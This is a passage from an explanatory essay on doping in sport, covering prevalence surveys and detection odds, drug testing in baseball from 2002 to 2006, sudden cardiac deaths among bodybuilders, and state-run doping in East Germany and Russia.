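These figures are probably too low. The survey was anonymous, and an outside team ran it, but it reached athletes through the agency that tests them, so dopers may have ignored the invitation or lied. But more than half the athletes came from sports with a low risk of doping, such as golf and badminton, so it is reasonable that the rate was lower than at a track and field championship.

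Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), in *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, combined 34 studies that had used methods like those at Daegu. Among competitive athletes, they estimated the following:

| Studies covering | Ever doped | Doped in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| Several sports | 22.6% (14.3–33.1%) | 14.1% (8.9–21.1%) |
| One sport | 12.7% (1.9–41.7%) | 12.7% (5.6–24.5%) |

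The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals. The lifetime figure for studies of a single sport could be from 2 to 42 percent, which is too wide a range to conclude that doping is rarer there. "Competitive" also includes schoolboys and university students, and most of the studies took place in Europe, so the averages may be a poor guide to doping at world championships. In the studies that checked, an average of 29 percent of participants hadn't followed the instructions.

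Petróczi, Sagoe and colleagues (2026), in *Charting the Scientific Landscape of Indirect Estimation Models in Doping Prevalence Research*, advise sports bodies to treat such estimates as "bounded indicators rather than definitive rates". They find that most estimates fall between 0 and 20 percent and regard those near 50 percent as inconclusive. Their caution about certainty is sensible, but it doesn't justify dismissing the higher figures. Ulrich and colleagues reply that the lower estimates mostly come from regional and national events, where less is at stake, so an unusually high figure could reflect a higher level of competition.

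The surveys all find more doping than drug tests do. According to Sagoe and colleagues, about 1 percent of tests find a prohibited substance each year, and authorities punish an estimated 0.6 to 0.7 percent of tested athletes. Among Olympic-level athletes, the share of positive tests stayed between about 1 and 2.5 percent from 1987 to 2013. That period includes the 1990s, when EPO was widespread in cycling and no test could detect it, so a low rate of positive tests is poor evidence that a sport is clean.

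### The chance of getting caught

Dividing the share of athletes whom the authorities punish by the share who dope gives a rough estimate of the chance that a doper gets caught in a given year. Davoren and colleagues report that USADA punished 32 of the 3,229 athletes it tested in 2021, and the table uses that share for the American athletes. The other rows use the worldwide figure of about 0.65 percent.

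| Estimate of past-year doping | Share who dope | Share punished | Chance that a doper is caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daegu, first survey | 43.6% | 0.65% | 1.5% |
| Daegu, lower bound of first survey | 30% | 0.65% | 2.2% |
| Daegu, second survey | 21.2% | 0.65% | 3.1% |
| Combined studies of several sports | 14.1% | 0.65% | 4.6% |
| American elite athletes | 6.5–9.2% | 1.0% | 11–15% |

The numbers come from different athletes and years, so they are only approximate. Some punished athletes broke the rules by accident, so the true chance of catching a deliberate doper is lower. The best athletes may be tested more than average, which would make their chance of being caught higher. Counting only the 2.9 percent of Americans who reported using the more serious drugs would raise the chance to as much as 34 percent, but only if they all answered honestly and every punishment involved one of those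 drugs.

With these reservations, detection looks too weak to deter a purely self-interested athlete in the original example, where the chance of being caught had to exceed 17.5 percent. If 0.65 percent of athletes are punished each year, the chance reaches that level only if no more than 3.7 percent are doping, well below most of the estimates. A 5 percent chance of being caught each year adds up to about 40 percent over ten years, but the winnings add up as well.

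Detection looks more useful where testing has also reduced what athletes can gain from doping. If doping gives only the smaller advantage described earlier, the chance of detection needed to deter it falls to between 5 and 10 percent. The American estimate is above that range, and the estimate from the combined studies is just below it. These thresholds depend on invented payoffs, so they can't show that any real sport has done enough. But they suggest that a test can help deter athletes by limiting their doses, even if it rarely catches them.

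Even with weak detection, the highest estimate for Daegu implies that more than half of the athletes had not doped in the past year. If the original example described everyone accurately, all of them would have. Some of those who abstained may have feared for their health, and others may compete in events where drugs help less. Many probably also object to cheating, as the answers to the Goldman question suggest.

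The disagreement over the surveys matters for athletes who object to cheating but don't want to lose to a cheat. In Eber's version of the doping game, with a 10 percent chance of detection, such an athlete stays clean only if he is more than 75 percent sure that his rival is clean. If he believes that 14 percent of athletes dope, he can be 86 percent sure about a randomly chosen rival and stays clean, but if he believes the figure is 44 percent, he can be only 56 percent sure and dopes. Publishing a high estimate, even an accurate one, could therefore encourage doping among athletes who would prefer a clean contest.

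Even a low estimate of doping may not reassure an athlete, because he usually competes against several rivals. In a final with eight runners, if 14 percent of athletes dope and their choices are independent, the chance that all seven of a runner's rivals are clean is only about one in three.

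## Baseball players accept drug testing, 2002 to 2006

An athlete who can't be sure that his rivals are clean might want everyone tested, himself included. Baseball players had an unusual chance to make that choice, because a professional league in the United States needs the players' union to agree to testing, while Olympic sports bodies can impose it. The union in Major League Baseball, the top North American league, opposed random testing for nearly 20 years. It agreed to a limited form in 2002, and a few months later some players tried to make sure that penalties would follow.

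In 2006, baseball's commissioner, Bud Selig, asked George Mitchell, a former US Senate majority leader, to investigate drug use in the league. *Report to the Commissioner of Baseball of an Independent Investigation* (Mitchell, 2007) drew on more than 700 interviews, most of them with club staff. Only 71 former players spoke to Mitchell. He also wrote to every active player asking for information, and none replied. The report is therefore better evidence of how the rules changed than of what most players thought about them.

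### Jobs and health

A baseball club has a fixed number of places, so a player who improves by taking steroids may put somebody else out of work. One former player told Mitchell that players often complained that a "guy is using steroids and he is taking my spot". Mitchell concluded that clean players had to either accept a disadvantage or start using illegal drugs.

Sports Illustrated's *Totally Juiced*, published in 2002, contained the first public admission of steroid use by a prominent former player. Ken Caminiti said he had used steroids in 1996, when he was voted the National League's most valuable player. By the end of that season his testosterone had fallen to 20 percent of the normal level, and he still needed weekly testosterone injections when he spoke to the magazine. Even so, he would not advise a young player against steroids if the man next to him was huge and "he's going to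 take your job and make the money".

Players knew that steroids could harm them, but many seem to have thought they could control the risk. In the Los Angeles Times' *Caminiti Admits Using Steroids*, Richie Sexson, who said he did not use them, described players giving up "five or 10 years, or whatever it takes off your life" to provide for their families. Jay Hoffman, a former professional athlete and an expert on steroids, told Mitchell that players who consider using such drugs don't see them as dangerous "if used properly". Caminiti thought much the same, blaming his hormone problems on taking twice the usual dose without a break. He later learned to alternate weeks on and off the drugs.

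Hoffman therefore expected health warnings alone to deter few players. He wanted clubs to also teach them how to get the same results through training, nutrition and legal supplements. This might help a player who wants to recover from an injury, which is why Caminiti started taking steroids. It would do less for a player competing for a job, because his rival can train just as well and also take steroids.

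### Why the union resisted

When the players' union first opposed random testing in the 1980s, the dispute was mainly about cocaine. The union's leader, Donald Fehr, doubted that testing was worthwhile and said it would violate players' privacy. In 1985, Commissioner Peter Ueberroth appealed directly to the players. He quoted the New York Mets' manager as saying the team had voted unanimously for testing, but the union disputed that players supported it overwhelmingly. Clubs then put testing clauses into about 550 players' contracts, but arbitrators struck out the clauses because they violated the league's existing agreement with the union.

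After these disputes, players had reason to distrust any testing that the owners proposed. The pitcher Curt Schilling supported testing, but in Sports Illustrated's *A Testy Issue* (2002) he imagined that a club that regretted a player's huge contract might void it by showing him a positive test. Others worried about false positives and leaks. According to the Associated Press' *Steroid issue clouds All-Star game* (2002), the Boston player Nomar Garciaparra laughed at the idea that results would stay confidential.

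Testing was also something the union could trade for concessions. The baseball writer Buster Olney told PBS that most players wanted a stronger programme but that union leaders did not want to concede the issue outside contract negotiations. The owners did not push very hard for testing either. They proposed some in 1994 but dropped it during a dispute over money, and Mitchell accepts the union's claim that economic issues mattered much more to the owners.

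Until 2002, the league had to negotiate with the union each time it wanted to test a player it suspected of using steroids. The negotiations usually took weeks, which gave the player time to stop. More than 25 players took such tests between 2000 and 2006, and none tested positive.

### What players said they wanted

In June 2002, USA Today polled 750 players, of whom 556 answered at least one question. The Associated Press reported that 79 percent would agree to independent testing for steroids and similar drugs, while 17 percent backed the union's position. Even if everyone who didn't respond opposed testing, about 59 percent of those approached would still have supported it. Players may have been more willing to agree because the poll specified "independent" testing, which meant the owners wouldn't run it.

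In the same poll, 44 percent said they felt pressure to take steroids. This result measures the pressure on athletes better than the Goldman question, which doesn't mention rivals, but athletes who feel pressure may not give in to it.

Clean players have reason to support testing because it restrains their rivals and is only a minor burden to them. If doping is a race to the bottom, some steroid users should support testing too. In the earlier example of two equal athletes, each expects 15 when both dope and 50 when testing keeps both clean. Both would therefore vote for effective testing, but neither would stop doping before testing began.

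Some baseball players seem to have thought much like Schelling's hockey players and the cyclists who asked for a stricter blood limit. Chad Curtis, a retired outfielder, told Sports Illustrated that he knew players who took steroids only to keep up with others and wanted testing because they would prefer not to take them. A minor-league player whom the magazine called Pete had used steroids for five years. He said, "this is not my choice. I'd rather not."

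The USA Today poll can't show how common this view was. If no more than 21 percent of players used steroids, all the supporters of testing could have been clean. If 30 percent did, as one longtime coach estimated for the worst period, then at least 9 percent of players must have both used steroids and supported testing. Caminiti's estimate that at least half used them would raise that minimum to 29 percent, but he later took it back. Some users might also have claimed to support testing in order to look clean.

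Curtis had polled his Texas Rangers teammates in 2001. More than half would accept steroid testing, but only about 10 percent would accept testing for amphetamines, which players had used for decades. This was an informal poll of one team, but it suggests that players did not want testing for its own sake. They may have accepted amphetamines as a normal part of the game, while steroids were changing which players got jobs.

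### The 5 percent trigger

Early in 2002, the owners proposed testing every player for steroids up to three times a year. The union did not respond at first. Caminiti's admission appeared at the end of May, and a Senate subcommittee questioned Fehr in June. In August, the union offered a more limited plan. In the Deseret News' *Players Agree To Steroid Test* (2002), the Dodgers' union representative, Paul Lo Duca, said that nobody in his clubhouse had argued against testing. "We want it," he said. The two sides reached an agreement on 30 August, just before a strike deadline.

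Under the deal, testers would first find out whether baseball had a serious steroid problem. In 2003, every player would take an anonymous test, and up to 240 players chosen at random would take a second. Nobody would face a penalty. If more than 5 percent of tests were positive, random testing with penalties would begin in 2004. Otherwise, tests would continue without penalties. Refusing a test would count as a positive result, presumably so that users couldn't avoid detection by staying away.

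The 5 percent trigger gave users a shared reason to stop for a few weeks. They knew roughly when the first tests would be, and the Los Angeles Times' *Mass Appeal Facing a Test* (2003) reported that people around baseball suspected some users had stopped taking steroids to keep positive tests below 5 percent. Atlanta's Chipper Jones said that players in every clubhouse had lost weight that spring.

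But users also had a collective problem, because each of them could keep taking steroids and hope that the others would stop. One player's test would change the total by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and he would face no personal penalty for a positive result.

Too few players stopped doping to keep positive tests below the 5 percent threshold. In November 2003, the league announced that between 5 and 7 percent of tests were positive. Mitchell counts 96 positives in 1,369 tests, while the Los Angeles Times' *Baseball to Impose Penalties for Steroid Use* (2003) gives a total of 1,438 tests. The union disputed 13 of the positives. Without them, the share was still about 6 percent, but only a dozen or so positives above the threshold.

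As Mitchell points out, the result almost certainly understated drug use, because players had plenty of warning and the tests could not detect human growth hormone.

### The White Sox players who nearly refused

In March 2003, 16 members of the Chicago White Sox initially declined to take the test. Their union representative, the pitcher Kelly Wunsch, told reporters that "it wasn't because they were on steroids". According to the Los Angeles Times, they wanted their refusals to count as positive tests, to help push the total past 5 percent and bring in penalties the following year. The newspaper estimated that about 60 positives would be enough, so these 16 players could have supplied more than a quarter of them.

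The players changed their minds after the union lawyer Gene Orza called. One source described the call as "threatening", while Fehr said there had only been confusion about a new programme. Wunsch said that refusing would not have been right for the other 29 teams. A report in the Southeast Missourian (2003) also says 16 players were ready to refuse and took the test after consulting Orza. Mitchell later repeated the story more cautiously, writing that some players had "reportedly" resisted for this reason. The main facts seem sound, but it is less certain that all 16 had the same motive.

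If they did, the episode is stronger evidence than a poll, because the players were prepared to act. Staying clean themselves would not have stopped their rivals from using steroids. For that, they needed penalties that applied to everybody, including themselves. Rob Manfred, who negotiated for the owners, thought the episode reflected a real disagreement among players, many of whom didn't want to be at a disadvantage to steroid users.

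Refusing carried little risk, however, because the survey was anonymous and had no penalties. By Wunsch's account, these players were also clean. Their protest shows that some clean players wanted a stricter rule, but the evidence that steroid users wanted one still depends mostly on Curtis and Pete.

### Public pressure and tougher penalties

The union may have agreed to testing mainly because of bad publicity. Sports Illustrated (2017) argues that the union's position was bound to change once Senator John McCain read the article about Caminiti. Some players also wanted to protect their reputations. Toronto's Vernon Wells told Fox News in August 2002 that players needed to clear their names after what Caminiti and another former star, Jose Canseco, had said. The USA Today poll took place two weeks after Caminiti's admission, so the scandal may have influenced the answers.

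Publicity only partly explains why players accepted testing. Curtis found that most of his teammates supported it the year before the scandal, and the White Sox players wanted more than the union had already conceded. An anonymous survey also couldn't clear any player's name. Many players probably wanted testing before 2002, and public pressure helped turn that wish into an agreement.

Public pressure had a clearer effect on the penalties, which became much harsher in 2005:

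| Positive steroid test | Rules for 2004 | Agreed in January 2005 | Agreed in November 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Treatment | 10 days | 50 games |
| Second | 15 days or a fine | 30 days | 100 games |
| Third | 25 days or a fine | 60 days | Permanent ban |

The January changes followed a federal investigation of BALCO, a California company that supplied athletes with steroids, and a warning from McCain that Congress might act. In the Lawrence Journal-World's *Steroid-testing agreement revealed*, Fehr said he would be surprised if the new rules didn't eventually solve the problem "virtually completely".

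Two months later, a committee of the House of Representatives held a hearing on steroids in baseball, where several famous players testified. Selig then asked the union to accept a 50-game suspension for a first offence. According to The New York Sun's *Players Would Accept Stiffer Drug Penalties*, the union offered 20 games. In November it accepted 50 and agreed to amphetamine testing, with no suspension for a first positive test.

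A 50-game suspension is nearly a third of a season, so it deters players much more than the treatment they would have received in 2004. The union's bargaining doesn't prove that its members opposed this change, because a player could want rules strict enough to deter his rivals and still worry about losing a third of a season over a mistaken test.

### What testing changed

In 2004, 12 of 1,133 tests were undisputed positives. A first positive led only to treatment, so nobody was suspended. The league suspended 12 players for positive steroid tests in 2005, two in 2006 and three in 2007. As in other sports, a small number of positive tests doesn't mean that few athletes are doping, but Mitchell concluded that the use of detectable steroids appeared to have fallen.

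Positive tests also became rarer in the minor leagues, where most players were outside the union and Selig had introduced testing without their consent in 2001. The share fell from 9.1 percent that year to 4.8 percent in 2002, even though a first positive still led only to treatment. By 2006, when a first positive meant a 50-game suspension, it was 0.36 percent. But some users may have become better at passing tests.

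Players also had fewer seasons of 50 or more home runs after testing began. Verducci (2012), in *To Cheat or Not to Cheat*, counts 18 such seasons in the nine years before testing and six in the nine years after. Steroids were probably not the only reason for the earlier total, since smaller ballparks and a smaller strike zone had also favoured hitters.

Many players switched to growth hormone because urine tests could not detect it. Kirk Radomski, a former New York Mets employee who sold drugs to players, told Mitchell that players switched even when they thought growth hormone was less effective than steroids. If they were right, testing reduced the advantage of doping even for players who evaded it, much as the biological passport seems to have done in cycling. This would have helped clean players, although growth hormone has its own health risks.

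The testing programme also had serious weaknesses. In November 2003, Orza told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that each player would have two tests within about a week at some point in the 2004 season. A player who passed both could then use steroids without being tested again until the next year. A former player told Mitchell that in September 2004 Orza had warned him of a test within the next two weeks. The union replied that it had agreed special measures with the league that year to deal with a threat to players' confidentiality.

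More scandals followed. At the 2005 House hearing, Rafael Palmeiro denied using steroids, but he tested positive less than two months later, according to ESPN's *Sosa tested positive in 2003*. Mitchell named dozens of players in 2007. In 2013, WFSU's *Do You Care If Ball Players Use Steroids?* repeated a report that the league would try to suspend about 20 players connected to a Miami-area clinic. Investigators found many of these cases through suppliers and their records, as the police had in the Festina affair.

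Garciaparra was right to doubt that the results would stay secret. In April 2004, federal agents investigating BALCO seized records of the 2003 survey, which allowed them to match names to the supposedly anonymous results. Mitchell found that the league and the union then temporarily suspended testing. In 2009, news reports named Alex Rodriguez and Sammy Sosa, two of the biggest stars of the period, as having tested positive in the survey. According to 6abc's *Sosa tested positive in 2003*, the union should have had the samples and records destroyed, but Fehr said there had not been enough time.

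## Bodybuilding: known deaths and little testing

Baseball players had a union that could negotiate for testing, but top bodybuilders mostly compete without effective tests. Judges reward muscle size, which steroids increase. The danger is well known because several famous competitors have died young.

The International Federation of Bodybuilding and Fitness (IFBB) holds more than 6,000 competitions a year and has a drug policy in line with the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) Code. But *Mortality in male bodybuilding athletes* (Vecchiato, Ermolao and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the latest available figures, the federation had sent only 80 samples for analysis, and 13 percent were positive. According to the sports magazine Sportstar, WADA declared the IFBB non-compliant in October 2022 for too little testing and anti-doping spending, and the IFBB did not dispute this. The International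 Testing Agency (ITA), which runs anti-doping programmes for sports bodies, took over the testing in May 2025 and had collected 269 samples from 164 athletes by November. ITA (2025) does not give the number of positives but calls it "significant", and adds that some athletes evaded or refused tests.

The IFBB Professional League is a separate organisation whose contests include Mr. Olympia, the most prestigious in the sport. *Bodybuilding Coaching Strategies Meet Evidence-Based Recommendations* reports that bodybuilders believe the league does not test for drugs and tacitly allows them, and that the rules on its website did not mention anti-doping.

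Strength sports can test athletes much more than bodybuilding does. In Olympic weightlifting, testers collected 3,068 samples in 2025, according to the sport's federation, the IWF (2026). Seven tests were positive that year, down from 28 in 2023. Some weightlifters may still be doping undetected, but they face a risk of detection that most bodybuilders do not.

### Counting the deaths

Vecchiato and colleagues identified 20,286 men who had entered at least one of 730 IFBB events between 2005 and 2020. They searched the web for each man's name with words for death in five languages, and two doctors checked every case. Over an average follow-up of about eight years, they found 121 deaths, at an average age of 45. They classed 46 as sudden cardiac deaths, which are unexpected deaths from a heart problem within an hour of the first symptoms, or within 24 hours of when the person was last seen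 well.

Eleven of those 46 men had competed within the previous year, and their average age was 35. The rate among current competitors was 32.83 sudden cardiac deaths per 100,000 athlete-years, or about one a year for every 3,000 competitors. One man collapsed on stage, and four others died within a week of a contest.

Professionals had about five times the amateurs' risk of death from any cause, according to the paper's results, though its abstract mistakenly gives this figure for sudden cardiac death. The professionals' rate of sudden cardiac death was about 16 times the amateurs' over the whole period and about six times among current competitors. Of the 100 men who had competed in the open category of Mr. Olympia, seven died, five of them from confirmed or presumed sudden cardiac death at an average age of 36.

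In October 2025, the same group published a study of women. Vecchiato, Ermolao and colleagues (2025), in *Mortality in female bodybuilding athletes*, used the same methods to follow 9,447 competitors and found 32 deaths, including ten sudden cardiac deaths. The rates were lower than the men's but again much higher among professionals:

| Sudden cardiac deaths per 100,000 athlete-years | Men | Women |
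|---|---|---|
| All athletes, whole period | 24.2 | 10.5 |
| Amateurs, whole period | 11.8 | 2.5 |
| Professionals, whole period | 193.6 | 54.0 |
| Current competitors | 32.8 | 11.7 |

Some of these rates are based on very few deaths. Only two of the women who died this way were amateurs, and only two were current competitors.

### What the studies cannot show

The researchers did not know which athletes took drugs. They found toxicology results or a history of drug use for only about 16 percent of the men who died. Other habits of competitive bodybuilders can harm the heart, including extreme dieting and deliberate dehydration before a contest. *Training, Pharmacological Ergogenic Aids, Dehydration, and Nutrition Strategies during a Peak Week* followed ten Brazilian amateurs through the last week before a competition. Their coach put them all on the same steroids and diuretics while they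 dieted and dehydrated themselves. If one of them had died, it would have been very hard to tell which part of the programme caused the death.

Autopsies give some evidence that steroids damage the heart. *Dead Bodybuilders Speaking from the Heart* (Escalante, Darrow and colleagues, 2022) examined the autopsy reports of six male bodybuilders who had reportedly died of heart-related causes before the age of 50. Their hearts were on average 74 percent heavier than a reference man's. The men's size may explain some of the difference, as they weighed 104 kilograms on average, but Vecchiato and colleagues say that such severe thickening of the heart is rare in healthy athletes and suggests steroid use. In the women's study, by contrast, the only two autopsies found signs of drug use but no enlarged heart.

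The web searches probably missed many deaths. The recorded death rate among male amateurs was 0.45 per thousand a year, about half the rate among the ordinary men in the Danish steroid study described earlier. Some of the difference may be real, because the two groups differ in age and country and athletes are often healthier than other people. *Death Rates of Elite and Professional American Athletes During Early Adulthood* (Orchard, Harmon and colleagues, 2026) found that well-known American athletes died less often than the general population between the ages of 21 and 40. But many amateur bodybuilders take steroids, and news outlets may never report the death of a little-known one.

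A professional's death is more likely to attract attention, so the reported gap in death rates between professionals and amateurs is probably too large. If the searches missed half of the amateur deaths and none of the professional ones, the professionals' death rate would still be about 3.5 times as high. The comparison also doesn't adjust for age. The studies give good reason to think top-level bodybuilding is dangerous, but they don't show how many of the deaths steroids caused.

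### What competitors know

*More drugs means more stress on my body* (2023) is based on interviews with 17 elite Australian strength athletes from federations that do not test for drugs. Most were powerlifters, who compete in the squat, bench press and deadlift, and five were bodybuilders. All used steroids and knew about the health risks, especially to the heart. One bodybuilder said that as a contest approached, she knew her "liver and kidneys are copping it". A powerlifter checked his blood pressure every three days. The drugs helped them recover faster, but they then trained harder, which put more stress on their bodies. The interviewer found participants through his own contacts and worked to reduce harm from drugs in the sport, so the participants may have been better informed than most users.

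*Non-medical use of exogenous testosterone and anabolic–androgenic substances in young men* finds that users often have limited knowledge of the harms, and that those who acknowledge the risks often don't think they are serious enough to justify stopping.

Boardley and Grix (2014), in *Moral disengagement and associated processes in performance-enhancing drug use*, interviewed 64 English bodybuilders who had doped, and 54 played down the harm. Some thought they could control side effects by doing enough research. One explained that people see a user who isn't "dropping dead" or in hospital and conclude that steroids can't be that bad. The interviewer asked specifically about several kinds of excuse, so some of the 54 might not have raised the point unprompted.

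These men knew that steroids could be harmful, but the harm is usually slow to appear, and careful users can tell themselves that it happens to careless ones. A famous bodybuilder's death may not change their minds, since they can blame it on diuretics or an excessive dose. Until 2025, nobody had systematically calculated death rates in the sport, so even well-informed competitors who had heard of deaths didn't know how common they were.

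A professional might not have stopped even with better figures. Five of 100 Mr. Olympia competitors suffered sudden cardiac death, a rate below the 7 to 14 percent risk that American athletes told González and colleagues they might accept for Olympic gold. Some of the professionals in Boardley and Grix's study also said they needed drugs to support their families.

### Rivalry and other motives

*The perfect storm* (Willmott, Thrower and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 mainly qualitative studies of competitive bodybuilders and found that competitors regarded drugs as mandatory for competing at a high level. Some wanted drug use to end throughout the sport, as the prisoner's dilemma predicts. *Investigation of eating and deviant behaviors in bodybuilders* (Chaba, D'Arripe-Longueville and colleagues) studied 16 bodybuilders and found that doping increased with commitment to competition.

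But rivalry can't be the only motive, because many people take steroids without entering contests. *Androgenic-anabolic steroids use among bodybuilders in western Iran* reports that 34.1 percent of competitors and 27.5 percent of non-competitors used them, a difference that was not statistically significant. In *A qualitative study of the motivations for Anabolic-androgenic steroid use*, Greenway and Price discuss low self-esteem and muscle dysmorphia (a preoccupation with not being muscular enough) as possible motives for long-term users. The studies that Willmott and colleagues reviewed also describe people who took up competitive bodybuilding to gain a sense of control or a new identity.

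People can compete over appearance. Men interviewed for *Men´s experiences of using anabolic androgenic steroids* said they feared falling behind friends who used the drugs, either in how much they could lift or in how popular they were with girls.

The motive matters because a ban on doping helps only athletes who would prefer that nobody doped. In the earlier examples, damage to health counted as a loss of 15. An athlete who values a bigger body at 20 will take steroids even if he never competes, and a rule that keeps everyone clean helps him only if it improves his chances of winning.

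Dependence can also keep people using steroids after they stop competing. Steroids suppress the body's own testosterone production, so a user who stops can feel worse than before he started. Some researchers think up to 30 percent of users become dependent. One of the Australian athletes knew someone who had "almost had a bit of an identity crisis" after giving up. Vecchiato and colleagues say that bodybuilders often keep much of the same lifestyle after they stop competing. Of the 46 men who had sudden cardiac deaths, 35 had not competed in the previous year's IFBB events, although the damage could date from their competitive careers.

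### Separate leagues

Athletes who want to take drugs could compete separately from those who don't. Powerlifting already works much like this. *Is a fair comparison between doping tested and doping untested powerlifters possible?* (Khudayarov, 2021) describes a clear division between tested amateur competitions and untested ones. Bodybuilding also has "natural" federations for athletes who say they don't use drugs.

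Clean athletes can then compete without persuading everyone else to give up doping. Athletes who want to use drugs can also compete elsewhere, which may give clean athletes the trust in their rivals that athletes in Eber's model need to stay clean.

Whether a bodybuilder joins the tested league depends partly on the prizes. Suppose two equal athletes in an untested league compete for a prize of 100. Both dope, and the harm to each one's health is equivalent to losing 15. Each therefore expects half the prize minus 15, or 35. In the tested league, two equal athletes who stay clean each expect half of a smaller prize. As before, a doper who gets caught there loses 200.

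| Prize in the tested league | Clean athlete expects there | Doped athlete expects in the untested league | Better choice | Detection needed to keep the tested league clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 35 | untested | 7.5% |
| 80 | 40 | 35 | tested | 12.5% |
| 100 | 50 | 35 | tested | 17.5% |

The tested league attracts these athletes only if its prize is above 70. If most of the money and status stay in the untested league, athletes who would prefer a clean sport still have a reason to compete there and dope. But a larger prize in the tested league also gives dopers more reason to enter it and beat clean rivals, so the league needs better testing as its prize grows.

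Separate leagues also make health information more useful. If athletes in the untested league learn that doping harms their health by 25 instead of 15, those who stay will still dope. But they now expect a net gain of only 25, so a tested league with a prize of 60 becomes the better choice. The cyclists who refused EPO were in a similar position if they had another career available. A warning is more likely to change what an athlete does if he has a good alternative to doping.

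Powerlifting provides some evidence that sorting works. Vecchiato and colleagues report that the International Powerlifting Federation tested ten times as many samples as the IFBB, and that the bodybuilders' rate of positive tests was about five times as high. In 2024, USADA signed a four-year contract to run the anti-doping programme of Powerlifting America, a national federation. In untested strength sports, all 50 athletes who completed a Finnish survey, *A Netnography and a Survey on Doping Use*, had used steroids. The survey recruited people active in online discussions of doping, so the share among all athletes in these sports could be lower.

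But a tested league isn't necessarily clean. An older paper, *Qualitative description of the prevalence and use of anabolic androgenic steroids*, surveyed US Powerlifting Team members who had competed internationally since 1988, and ten of the 15 who replied admitted using steroids. The IFBB's 80 samples also gave clean athletes very little protection.

Bodybuilding's most prestigious contests are in the untested league. An athlete earns professional status by placing highly at regional or national events, so the pressure to dope can begin long before he could win much money. A natural (drug-tested) federation can offer him a fairer contest, but winning there won't qualify him for Mr. Olympia.

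Separate leagues also do nothing to stop athletes in the untested league from taking larger and larger doses to keep up with each other. One bodybuilder told Boardley and Grix that he took about 1,500 milligrams of drugs a week before a major competition, and said that many national competitors took at least 2,000 and some professionals took 8,000 to 10,000. He was comparing himself favourably with heavier users, so he may have exaggerated their doses. Cycling's 50 percent haematocrit rule at least discouraged the largest doses of EPO, but untested bodybuilding has no similar limit on steroids.

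A limit on body weight might help. In the "classic physique" division, competitors must stay below a maximum weight for their height, which reduces the reward for getting bigger. Vecchiato and colleagues found about 6 sudden cardiac deaths per 100,000 athlete-years in this division, compared with 28 in the division with no weight limit. The lower figure comes from only two deaths, and men who choose classic physique may already be smaller or more cautious. But officials can enforce the limit without drug testing, by measuring competitors' height and weight.

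## States and regulators with a stake in the result

A testing programme works only if the people running it want to catch dopers, and they may not. A government gains prestige from medals, and a sports federation can lose fans and sponsors when a star tests positive.

### East Germany

East Germany's government gave its athletes performance-enhancing drugs. *Staatsdoping im DDR-Leistungssport* (Spitzer and Bley, 2026) describes how the ruling party used sport to advertise socialism during the Cold War. The country won 577 Olympic medals with a population of about 17 million. Its training centres and clubs experimented with stimulants in the early 1960s and with steroids from 1964. As competition grew and drug tests became more frequent, the state took over buying, distributing and studying the drugs. In 1974, the secret State Plan 14.25 extended the programme across elite sport. The programme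 reached up to an estimated 15,000 athletes, most of them minors.

Officials decided each year which drugs to give and how much. Staff told athletes the drugs were vitamins or protein, or hid them in their food, and nobody asked the athletes or their parents for consent. The official minimum age was 16, but a flexible rule about "biological maturity" allowed staff to start giving drugs to some children of primary school age.

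Unlike the dopers in cycling, baseball and bodybuilding, these athletes did not know they were doping. Hamilton and Vande Velde knew they were breaking the rules when they accepted testosterone, but a girl who thinks she is taking vitamins hasn't decided to dope, so pressure from doped rivals can't explain why she takes the drugs. The officials knew about the harm, as secret-police reports from the time recorded growth disorders, heart problems and liver disease, including tumours.

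Knowing the truth about the drugs might not have been enough to protect the athletes, because anyone who refused them faced threats, for example to their education. Germans still argue about whether an athlete could have escaped the programme. But parents who knew would at least have had a reason to take their children out of the sport.

Haugen's model describes the officials better than the athletes. In the earlier example, the prize was worth 100, the penalty for a positive test was 200 and the damage to health counted as 15. Officials who share the prize and the penalty but not the damage to health can ignore the 15, so the chance of detection has to exceed 25 percent to deter them, instead of 17.5 percent. If doctors discover that the drug is twice as harmful, the officials' best choice stays the same unless they care about the athletes' health.

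The former athletes are in poor health. Spitzer and Bley cite a study, conducted with a victims' association, in which 25 percent reported heart disease and 27 percent cancer. In another, three quarters of the athletes who underwent a medical assessment had osteoarthritis, compared with 29 percent of Germans in their fifties. Sick people are more likely to join a victims' association or seek an assessment, so these figures probably exaggerate the damage among all 15,000. Drugs weren't the only cause either. Children at the state's sports schools trained up to 30 hours a week, and more than half of the former athletes in a recent study said their coaches had emotionally abused them.

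From 1998, German prosecutors charged 67 people, and courts convicted 49 of them. Seventeen received suspended prison sentences. The government later paid 1,643 former athletes €10,500 each. To get a regular pension for their injuries, athletes have to show which drugs they took, in what doses and when. That is almost impossible because the state that ran the programme kept it secret and hid the drugs from them.

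### Russia

East Germany doped its athletes before WADA and its common Code existed. Russia had accepted both, but the system still relied on each country's own agency and laboratory for much of the anti-doping work.

In late 2014, the Russian runner Yuliya Stepanova and her husband, who had worked for the national anti-doping agency, told the German broadcaster ARD about widespread doping in Russian athletics. WADA set up a commission under its former president Dick Pound. In November 2015, the commission described a "deeply rooted culture of cheating" that involved coaches, doctors, officials and the Moscow laboratory. The world athletics federation suspended Russia within days. In 2020, a French court convicted the federation's former president, Lamine Diack, of corruption for taking money to cover up suspected doping by Russian athletes.

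After Grigory Rodchenkov, the former head of the Moscow laboratory, made further allegations, WADA asked the Canadian law professor Richard McLaren to investigate. In two 2016 reports, McLaren described a scheme directed by the sports ministry in which officials protected athletes from detection, including at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. He found that more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 sports had taken part or benefited. Russian officials admitted failings but denied that the state had run a doping programme.

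Protection of this kind also harms athletes in countries with honest testing. Suppose two equal athletes would each face a 20 percent chance of detection if they doped. As in the original example, that is enough to keep them clean, and each expects 50. One government then starts hiding nine out of ten positive tests, so its athlete's chance of getting caught falls to 2 percent. His expected loss from doping is now only 19, so he dopes and expects 81. His rival still faces strict tests, stays clean and expects nothing. If the rival's government protected him too, both would dope and each would expect 31. That is worse for both than a clean contest, but much better for the rival than being the only one to obey the rules. Governments can therefore push each other into hiding positive tests, just as athletes push each other into doping.

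The cover-up also made it hard to punish individuals. In 2017, WADA accepted the closure of 95 of the first 96 cases from McLaren's work because there was too little evidence. The following February, the Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned the Olympic bans of 28 Russians for the same reason. Sports bodies turned to collective penalties instead. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) suspended Russia's Olympic committee before the 2018 Winter Games but let 168 Russians compete as neutrals.

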